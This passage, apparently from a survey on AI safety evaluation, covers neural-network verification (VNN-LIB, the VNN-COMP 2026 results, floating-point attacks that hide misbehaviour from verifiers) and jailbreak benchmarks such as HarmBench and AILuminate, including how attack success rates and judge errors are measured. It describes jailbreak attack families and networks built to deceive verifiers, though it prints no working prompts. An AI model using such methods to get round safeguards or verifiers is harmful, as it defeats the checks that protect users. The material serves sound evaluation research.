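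Zhang and colleagues also tried to show that GPT-2's choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) would stay the same. They succeeded for 45 of 50 texts when they compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they compared all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified attention in 41.1% of cases, which took about 45 minutes per text.

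Two details weaken these results. First, the calculation for later layers includes an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and then multiplied by a safety factor of up to two. They describe their results as sound, and an extensive attack found no counterexample, but both the samples and the attack could have missed the worst case. Second, the permitted changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, which is too small to replace one word with another.

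In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) built a region around all the synonyms of each word to cover changes that a user could actually type. They verified one layer at a time, bounding how far the layer's output can be from that of a simplified network that researchers use as a stand-in to interpret what the layer computes. Their main results are for GPT-2, and they report that the method also works on the stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B. A proof for one layer of a billion-parameter model doesn't establish what the whole model will answer, and they write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model."

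They propose verifying the layers separately and then joining the proofs. Two proofs can be joined only if every output the earlier layer can produce lies within the input region that the later layer's proof covers. Their regions are still too small for this. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, for example, the region would have to be about five times larger.

### Which properties someone can write down

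The user also has to define the permitted inputs and the required output mathematically, a limit that faster verifiers would not remove. For example, the user can specify that the answer must stay the same when no pixel of a photograph changes by more than 2/255, but that specification covers only that one photograph.

Engineers can state much broader properties when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, and the developers wrote ten properties over ranges of those inputs. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part. Some of the properties for these networks set bounds on the estimate for given ranges of sensor readings, without reference to any particular example.

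Photographs have no such inputs, since no simple formula over pixel values describes every picture of a stop sign. One workaround is to put a second network in front of the classifier. In another of the competition's test sets, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control how far to slant it, and passes the slanted image to the classifier. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks all permitted values of those numbers. Its proof covers every image the generative network can produce, which may not include every way a real person slants a digit.

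Verifying models on text is even harder because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, although a property over all texts up to a given length is well defined. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to check every one in the worst case. Verification becomes practical only if the verifier can use a compact description of the set of texts, such as a pattern that defines it.

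The safeNLP test set shows how much researchers currently simplify the problem. Its networks classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. An existing language model converts each sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then draws a box around those lists and tries to prove that a small network of about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

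The requirement "the model never gives a harmful answer" lacks both parts of a specification, because nobody has a compact description of everything users might type or a formula for harm. A developer could add a second model that scores answers for harm and require the score to stay low. But a proof would then be about the score, which can be wrong, and the verifier would have to analyze two large language models instead of one.

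### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

A verifier's proof usually assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in the 32-bit format that many networks use, because that format can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down. With 64 bits, the answer is 1. Changing the order of the additions can also change the result, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

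Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack on verifiers. They took a network that classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly and added a few units that compute sums like the one above. Those units make the network give wrong answers when a sum comes out differently from usual. One altered network still scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit.

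Szász and colleagues made four kinds of altered network, one sensitive to precision and three to the order of addition, and ran eight verifiers on them. A verifier that covered every way of running the network should have certified no images. Every verifier missed the precision-sensitive network and at least one of the others. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, each missed three of the four. One of those three did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so missing it is more a theoretical failure than a practical one.

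These networks were built to deceive, and an honest developer's network is much less likely to contain such a sum. But an auditor who receives a network from someone else can't assume the developer was honest. Testing ordinary accuracy on the machine that will run the network would reveal a drop to 0.11%, but could easily miss a version that changed only a few chosen answers.

Smaller discrepancies can also occur without malice. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic the output sometimes falls. To find out whether such errors add up to a wrong answer, a verifier would have to analyse the program that runs the network, and tools that do this can't yet handle large networks.

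Szász and colleagues consider keeping the computing environment fixed a partial solution. Bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations as the deployed program, and if that program always performs the operations in the same order. A developer who wants the proof to apply after release would therefore have to choose the hardware, software and batch size before verification, and verify again after changing any of them.

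## VNN-LIB and VNN-COMP: a common format and an annual competition for verifiers

A developer who relies on a proof has to trust the verifier that produced it. One way to check a verifier is to give it and other verifiers the same problem and compare their answers. Verification researchers have agreed on two file formats for this, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property. Since 2020 they have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems.

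VNN-LIB standardises the verification problem and lets each team solve it by any method, whereas CleverHans and AutoAttack standardise the attack algorithms themselves. This works better for verifiers than it would for attacks, because a property either holds or doesn't, so if two verifiers give contradictory results, at least one is wrong. Two attacks can have different success rates on the same model without either being faulty.

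### A query, line by line

The invented network used earlier to explain α,β-CROWN has two inputs, a and b, which both lie between −1 and 1. The claim is that its output y never exceeds 2.5. In the style of VNN-LIB 1.0, the query is:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 2.5))
```

X0 and X1 stand for a and b, and Y0 stands for y. The comparison sign comes before the two values it compares, so the first line means that X0 is at least −1. The first four lines give the permitted inputs, and the last line is the negation of the claim.

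The verifier must determine whether any input makes all five lines true at once. Such an input would be a counterexample, since it is permitted and pushes y above 2.5. If the verifier finds one, it returns "satisfiable" and supplies the input. If it proves that none exists, it returns "unsatisfiable", which means it has proved the claim. Here the result is "unsatisfiable", as the earlier proof showed. With 1.5 in place of 2.5, it would be "satisfiable".

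A robustness query for a CIFAR-10 classifier has the same two parts. The input part has 6,144 bounds, a lower and an upper bound for each of the 3,072 inputs. The output condition is that at least one of the nine wrong classes outscores the correct one, written as nine comparisons joined by "or".

The network is in a separate ONNX file, whereas a query in SMT-LIB, the older language on which VNN-LIB is modelled, contains the whole problem. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the separation is deliberate, because it lets a verifier work directly on the file the developer will deploy.

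### Four faults and a new version

Roy and colleagues list four faults in version 1.0 and correct them in version 2.0.

| Fault in version 1.0 | Consequence | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal syntax | Teams wrote their own parsers, which accepted incompatible variants of the language | A formal grammar |
| Low expressiveness | A query could cover only one network with one input array and one output array | Several networks, inputs and outputs, and access to values inside a network |
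| No types | A query could not state whether to assume exact or rounded arithmetic | The user declares a type for every input and output |
| No semantics | Nobody could prove that a tool was answering the right question | A mathematical definition of what each query asks |

VNN-LIB couldn't express some properties, so researchers changed the networks they were verifying. In one competition test set, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the property involves sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB couldn't express. The researchers built the calculation into the network instead. In another, for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. In both cases, the verifier examines a different file from the one that would run in practice. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB lets a query compare inputs with outputs directly, but its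 grammar still has no sine or cosine.

The new version also allows questions about two copies of a network. This query asks whether raising a can ever lower y in the invented network:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
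(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The second copy has the same b and an equal or higher a, and the last line requires its output to be lower. The answer is "unsatisfiable" because raising a raises both a + b and a − b. The "equal-to" line lets the verifier reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A similar keyword covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

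The word "real" in a query means the verifier may assume exact arithmetic. Roy and colleagues included this option because many existing verifiers work that way and would otherwise fail to comply with the standard. The option doesn't make these verifiers' proofs hold for the deployed program, but it lets an auditor see the assumption. A user who wants a proof about 32-bit arithmetic can write "float32" instead.

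ONNX posed a harder problem, because it changes with each release and has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Roy and colleagues therefore list what VNN-LIB needs from any model format, such as its number types, a way to refer to values inside a network, and the function that each network computes. They call a completed list a network theory. Each ONNX version has its own network theory, so VNN-LIB doesn't have to change when a release adds a number type. The verifier reads the ONNX version from the model file.

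This makes VNN-LIB precise, but a query's full meaning also depends on the ONNX part, which nobody has formally defined. A working group began defining a subset of ONNX in 2024 but, as of 2026, had not announced a release date.

According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 test sets in the main part of the 2026 competition came in both versions of VNN-LIB. Tools could handle most of the version 2.0 queries and used version 1.0 for the rest. Four other test sets came only in version 2.0, and between two and five of the thirteen tools solved at least one query in each.

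### The rules of the competition

A competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a test set. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines. Each team chooses one of three machines of equal cost, one with many processor cores and two with a graphics processor.

The teams also choose their tools' parameters. They know the networks in advance, so they can tune a tool for a particular classifier, but usually not for a particular image, because they may not know the exact problems. According to VNN-COMP's website, anyone who proposes a test set must include a way to generate its problems from a random seed. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, teams had to fix their parameters before the organisers published the final problems.

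A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that runs out of time or gives no answer gets zero, and there is no bonus for speed. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the chance of the answer being found wrong is below one in sixteen.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each test set gets 100, and add up the results. Negative totals count as zero. Every test set has the same weight, so one problem is worth 8.3 points in a set of twelve but less than 0.1 in the largest set, which has 1,080 problems.

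### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from seven in the 2025 ranking. The table gives their results in the regular track, which had 3,373 problems and a maximum score of 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
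| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, or shared it, on 21 of the 24 test sets. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The common format and the public test sets from earlier years probably helped, because they gave the team thousands of problems on which to check the generated code.

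Bright solved more problems than NNV or CORA but finished below both. It supports fewer kinds of network and entered fewer test sets, and because each test set has equal weight, tools that enter more of them tend to score higher.

### How the organisers decide who is wrong

For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a working counterexample. If it does, any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If no tool supplies a working counterexample, the reported proof counts as correct.

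The penalty had its largest effect on safeNLP, the set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones:

$$963 \times 10 - 86 \times 150 = -3{,}270$$

It therefore got zero for the whole set. If it had left those 86 problems unanswered, it would have scored 89.2 and beaten PyRAT to third place overall by about a point. Agate also got zero on safeNLP, with 661 wrong answers. Its developer says a late bug in the code for writing out counterexamples made them invalid. Once a tool's total on a test set is below zero, further errors there do not lower its score.

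Under the rule, tools can also earn points for unproven claims. ACT received full marks for claiming to have proved all 200 properties in a set of small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The α,β-CROWN team had built the set by removing images for which an attack had found an adversarial example, so counterexamples were unlikely. The team warns that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's claim could be true, but the tool made ten errors on two test sets that several other tools solved completely. Discounting all 200 of ACT's answers would not change the ranking.

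SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers "unsatisfiable" if those outputs satisfy the property, without attempting a proof. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. They still earned points on 204 problems, and SobolBox got full marks on two test sets alongside real verifiers. Anyone who needs a guarantee can't use such an answer, even when it is right. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with every "unsatisfiable", which would rule out these answers.

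### Checking counterexamples exactly

Scoring depends on counterexamples, so the organisers need a reliable way to check them, but rounding makes this difficult. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the query's conditions within a small tolerance, which could cause a true property to be judged false.

Suppose the claim about the invented network is y ≤ 2, which is true because the maximum of y is exactly 2, at a = 1 and b = 0. A tool might return a = 1.00005 and b = 0 as a counterexample, where y is 2.0001. That input is outside the permitted range, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would allow it. One tool could then earn points for proving the claim and another for refuting it.

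In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They ran the network on each submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and compared the output with the query.

| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Points | Effect on tools that claimed a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the permitted range | Any | −150 | None |
| Permitted | Violates the property | 10 | −150 |
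| Permitted | Within 10⁻⁴ of violating it | 10 | None |
| Permitted | Further away | −150 | None |

The third row protects tools whose calculation rounds slightly differently from the organisers'. But two tools can still give opposite answers and both get full marks. In the example, a tool could submit a = 1 and b = 0 because its rounding gives a y just above 2.

The published results contain at least one such case. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 adaptive cruise control problems in the competition's second track, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so each must have contradicted at least one of α,β-CROWN's proofs, yet none of the three lost points. The likely explanation is that a counterexample was correct only within the tolerance. A developer who gets conflicting answers like these should treat the property as unproved.

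Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds. Fixing the software version makes the decisions repeatable, but a different version might lead to a different decision in a borderline case.

### Problems with known answers

Two test sets check verifiers against answers known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the first, SAT ReLU, from logic formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, with between 2 and 100 variables, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. A verifier should find a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

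Manino's networks have one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. A simple construction of that size shows how the encoding can work. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the clause "p or q or not r", the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q)$$

gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

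In-between values would allow a false solution, since setting every input to ½ makes this unit zero as well. The second output prevents this by adding up

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

over all the variables. This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The query requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0, which only a genuine solution to the formula can achieve.

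Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100 problems. CORA gave one wrong answer and SuperSimple gave fourteen.

The α,β-CROWN team built the second set, SoundnessBench, by hiding counterexamples that attacks such as PGD tend to miss. A tool that treats a failed search as a proof will get these problems wrong. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 problems correctly and one wrongly, for 590 − 150 = 440 points. Vibecheck came first with 530 points because it answered 53 correctly and made no mistakes.

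These two sets make up less than 5% of the regular track, but they account for every recorded error by α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple. On other test sets, a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the tools may have made more errors than the results table shows.

Passing both sets is good evidence about simple networks but much weaker evidence about complex ones. The SAT ReLU networks have at most 35,000 parameters, and neither set includes attention layers, so neither can be used to check a claim like ACT's about vision transformers. The organisers plan to test soundness more rigorously and to explore using known answers directly in the scoring.

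### What the ranking rewards

The competition measures how well each tool performs when its developers configure it. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, instead ran eight verifiers at their default settings, as a typical user would. The tests covered 79 image classifiers and took about one year of GPU time and sixteen years of CPU time. Of 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems, 2,364 were solved by at least one of the three GPU tools, but only 1,048 were solved by all three.

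König also measured how much each verifier added to the others and concluded that the best ones complement one another strongly, which suggests that the gap is not just the result of one weak tool. The 2022 competition showed the same pattern, though a ranking by total score does not show it. nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on one category of networks, but each solved many problems that the other could not.

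The 2026 results appear to weaken the case for using several verifiers to solve more problems. α,β-CROWN left only 209 of the 3,373 problems unsolved, and 77 of those were in the vision transformer set, where only ACT claimed to have solved more. In the other sets, the other twelve tools together could have solved at most 132 problems that α,β-CROWN did not. α,β-CROWN may solve fewer problems for users who don't tune it, and a second verifier is still useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

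Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple in VNN-COMP to see how well a non-expert could do. It runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting the problem. It solved about half as many problems as α,β-CROWN, including 149 of 150 in a malware classification set, but proved no properties in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets. A verifier this simple may be enough for a developer whose network is easy to verify.

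The participating teams also decide which test sets count toward the main ranking. A set enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the others go into a separately scored extended track. Six sets missed the regular track in 2026, including the four that required VNN-LIB 2.0, so the properties that only the new format can express had no effect on the main ranking. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the votes. Teams have a reason to vote for problems that their own tools can handle, but all four sets were new, so teams may simply have been cautious.

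Teams can propose test sets too, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24. This doesn't seem to have helped the team, since the only three sets on which its tool missed the top score were ones it had proposed. Six of the competition report's nine authors also belong to teams that entered tools. The organisers publish the results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the ranking.

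The scores don't reflect how useful a property would be in practice. In one set, classifiers recognise indoor objects from a robot's camera, and the properties cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of those 100 problems, but a moving robot's camera would leave the proven range almost immediately.

### Who pays for the computing

Running every tool on rented machines is expensive. A single tool that ran to the time limit on every 2026 problem would need 147.5 hours, and there were thirteen tools. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, helped pay for the computing.

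In 2026 the organisers released the software that runs the competition. A team can install it on its own server and test a tool under the competition's procedure before submitting it. This saves the organisers money and makes it easier to move the competition off Amazon's machines later. The arrangement assumes that every team has a suitable server, and the organisers have asked teams without one to contact them.

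The release could help people outside the competition. Before accepting a verifier's proofs, an auditor could test it on SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, using the same version and settings as the developer.

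## HarmBench and AILuminate: standard adversarial tests for language models

Verifiers and image attacks need a perturbation budget and a correct answer for each input, which chatbots lack. A user seeking help with a crime can type anything, in any language and at any length. The model may also refuse and then comply anyway, or give instructions that don't work, and someone has to decide whether those responses count as failures.

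Robust accuracy is undefined without a budget, so testers cannot bound it. They report an attack success rate instead, usually for jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get round a model's safeguards. Two teams can compare their rates only if they use the same list of forbidden behaviours, the same attacks, the same number of attempts and the same judge.

### HarmBench

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to fix all four. They had found nine different test set-ups in ten earlier papers on automated attacks, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest. Varying how much the model could write before the judge read its answer changed success rates by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not agreed on a length. HarmBench sets it at 512 tokens.

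HarmBench lists 510 behaviours that most people would not want a public chatbot to show, in seven subject areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material and 110 come with an image. Background material makes a request harder to satisfy with a search engine. In a small check, one of the researchers tried searching for answers to 20 of HarmBench's requests with background material and 20 requests from each of two older collections. A search was enough for 55% of the requests from one older collection, 50% from the other and none from HarmBench.

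During the test, each model gives its most likely answer, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. This makes the test repeatable, but chatbots in public use normally vary their answers, so a real attacker may get a different answer by asking again.

For most behaviours, the judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained. It counts a clear attempt to comply as a safety failure even if, for example, the resulting code would not run. Otherwise a model could look safe merely because it was incompetent. The team also tested judges on three kinds of tricky answer: a refusal followed by compliance, a harmless paragraph on a random subject, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many judges from earlier papers did badly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that the HarmBench judge agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does.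 The judge is open, so its developer can't change or withdraw it without warning, as can happen with a commercial model.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. Within a model family, size made no difference to robustness between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, except on copyrighted text. Robustness varied widely between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. The models are old now, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

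The team also trained a model to resist one optimisation-based attack. The attack succeeded against this model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models in the study. The training helped less against other types of attack, much as training image classifiers on FGSM did not protect them against PGD.

HarmBench soon became one of the standard tests. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran it and four other public tests on 24 models. They wanted results from the same set of tests because each developer was reporting a different handful. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024.

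### AILuminate and its jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate measures how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts, in English and French, that don't try to bypass their safeguards. It is maintained by MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies, universities and other organisations. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. They come in two parallel sets, a public one for practice and a hidden one for official grades.

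*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, which adds attacks to this. The benchmark first sends a system 1,200 unmodified prompts, and a judge labels whether each answer violates the benchmark's safety standard. Software then rewrites every prompt with each of a set of publicly known attacks, including templates, encodings and optimisation-based methods, and the same judge labels the new answers. The main result is the resilience gap, the difference between the share of safe answers without attacks and the share under attack.

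These 1,200 prompts come from AILuminate's public practice set, not the hidden one. MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it used or which systems it tested.

A small gap between a system's scores on plain and attacked prompts can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, one system gives violating answers to 40% of plain prompts and 45% of attacked ones, while another gives them to 2% and 12%. The first has the smaller gap, 5 points versus 10, but the second is much safer in both tests. Goel and colleagues therefore report both scores as well as the gap.

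The score under attack averages the results of all the attacks, as in DEEPSEC, so it understates what an attacker can do by picking the best one. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs to succeed only once and say that their grades are not an assessment of risk. They record the result of every attack on every prompt, so they could also report the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeded.

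The grades compare each system with a reference system, a fairly small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The last column gives the grade boundaries from MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. These boundaries imply that about 15.4% of the reference system's answers were violating.

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
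| Very Good | Up to half the reference system's share | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | Three times or more | 46.3% or more |

"Good" is a relative term here, since a system can earn it with more than a fifth of its answers judged violating.

MLCommons tested 39 text systems. Without attack, three were rated Very Good and none Excellent. Under attack, 29 systems dropped one grade and six dropped two, and none did better than Good. A smaller trial with images covered five systems. Following its policy for benchmarks in development, MLCommons tested only open-weight systems and published the results anonymously, so a company choosing a chatbot cannot tell which systems lost a grade.

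Goel and colleagues planned a version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June the MLCommons website still listed version 0.5 as a draft. The latest document, version 0.7, appeared in February 2026. It describes a method for choosing attacks and is "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026).

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that most jailbreak tests pick attacks without a stated reason, so an auditor can't tell whether the selection is representative. Well-publicised attacks tend to dominate these tests, and a developer can score well by blocking those alone. To address this, version 0.7 sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model, with a rule that puts each prompt in exactly one category, so a tester can sample evenly across the categories.

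The method covers attacks made in a single message but leaves out conversations over several turns and instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attack success rates for single messages and for conversations on the same models. The rates differed by as much as 55 points, and neither was higher for every model. A model's good grade for single messages is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists attacks in a longer conversation.

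### The number of attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a prompt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. One attempt succeeds 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A tester can therefore report either 5% or 64% for the same model and attack. The table also includes a second invented model, on which the attack always works for 5% of the prompts and never works for the rest.

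| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt has a 5% chance | 5% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |

The two models have the same attack success rate after one attempt, but an attacker who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed against the first. A tester can't calculate the success rate for twenty attempts from the single-attempt rate alone.

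Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published study by Huang and colleagues, who had reported an 89% success rate for their new attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. They had judged one answer per prompt for the old attack, but for the new one they had collected 392 answers per prompt and judged the most promising. With that many tries, a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The new attack may still be better, but the two percentages don't show that it is.

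Chouldechova and colleagues then tested prompts without any jailbreak. They took 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues that had compared 17 jailbreak methods, and collected 50 answers to each unaltered prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat, using a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so the five-point difference may mean nothing. But an attack hasn't been shown to work if it does no better than repeating the unaltered prompt, and papers that count a success when any of many attempts works rarely include this comparison.

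Many of the 160 prompts are not harmful. Some ask for tips on using adult dating apps or ask how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, might break them for seven, and would not break them for two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that the models were failing to follow the policy. Many of those successes were probably answers that the policy allowed.

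One remedy is to measure how much an attacker must spend to succeed. If each attempt costs $2 and has a 5% chance of success, an attacker will need 20 attempts on average and spend $40. A tester who makes more attempts raises the success rate but not this estimate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, takes a similar approach, ranking four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Such estimates still depend on which attacks the testers know.

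### How much the judge matters

Judges make two kinds of error, and they affect the result differently. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. On average, the tester will report

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems, where half of each system's answers are harmful (α = 0.5). The judge is 80% accurate on both. It flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, so the reported rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%. On the second system it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. The second system looks 14 points worse only because the judge errs differently on its answers.

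Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one model's characteristic way of answering safely for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some attacks also make a model produce confused text that judges tend to count as a success, which inflates the attacks' measured success rates.

Goel and colleagues published error rates for the five judges they considered for the jailbreak benchmark. They used 921 answers with known labels, covering all twelve hazards, and applied every attack to these answers. The last column shows the formula's result for an invented system whose true rate of violating answers is 20%.

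| Judge | Violating answers passed as safe | Safe answers flagged | Reported rate if the truth is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

The same system could appear to fail 4% or 78% of the time, depending on the judge. Judge 4 comes closest to 20%, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out at that rate. Goel and colleagues chose judge 1 because they consider it worse to miss a violating answer than to flag a safe one. They say judge 1's accuracy would be too low for a version 1.0, and they rely on the comparison with a reference system to offset some of the error. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on both systems.

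The grades suggest that the judge's 29.7% false-positive rate doesn't apply to every system. If it did, the judge would flag 29.7% of a perfectly safe system's answers, and the system would be graded Fair. At least two systems were graded Good under attack, so the judge must have flagged less than 23.1% of their safe answers.

Judge error could also produce a resilience gap where none exists. In the image trial, the same judge model, with different instructions, wrongly flagged only 9.0% of safe answers to prompts without an attack. If its error rate is the same on text prompts without an attack, a system that never gave a violating answer could have 9.0% of its answers flagged without an attack and 29.7% under attack, an apparent gap of about 21 points. Jailbreaks work on many models, so judge error alone is unlikely to explain the fall in grades, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

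Better judges may be possible for narrower tests. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) reports 92% accuracy for a judge of one type of jailbreak conversation. The jailbreak was tried on nine recent models with 25 test cases, and all nine were vulnerable to some degree. The 92% isn't directly comparable with the figures above, because accuracy combines the two kinds of error and depends on how many of the answers were harmful.

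If a tester knows t and f for the system and attack in question, the formula can be solved for α. For judge 1 and a reported rate of 40.3%, that gives

$$\alpha = \frac{0.403 - 0.297}{0.829 - 0.297} \approx 0.20$$

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method so that readers can make such corrections. MLCommons likewise concluded from its work on version 0.7 that averages can hide a judge's blind spots, and that testers should check judges on each family of attacks. Both recommendations require paying people to label many more answers, work that automatic judges were meant to save.

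### Public and hidden prompts

Chu and colleagues had published the 160 prompts, so Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless questions among them and repeat the test without an attack. If the prompts had been hidden, outsiders would have had only the success rates. HarmBench is also public so that outsiders can check it, and anyone can rerun it with a test harness such as Inspect.

Developers can train a model on public prompts. HarmBench has 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning on the test behaviours. Because these are also public, the rule depends on developers being honest and keeping the prompts out of training data collected from the web.

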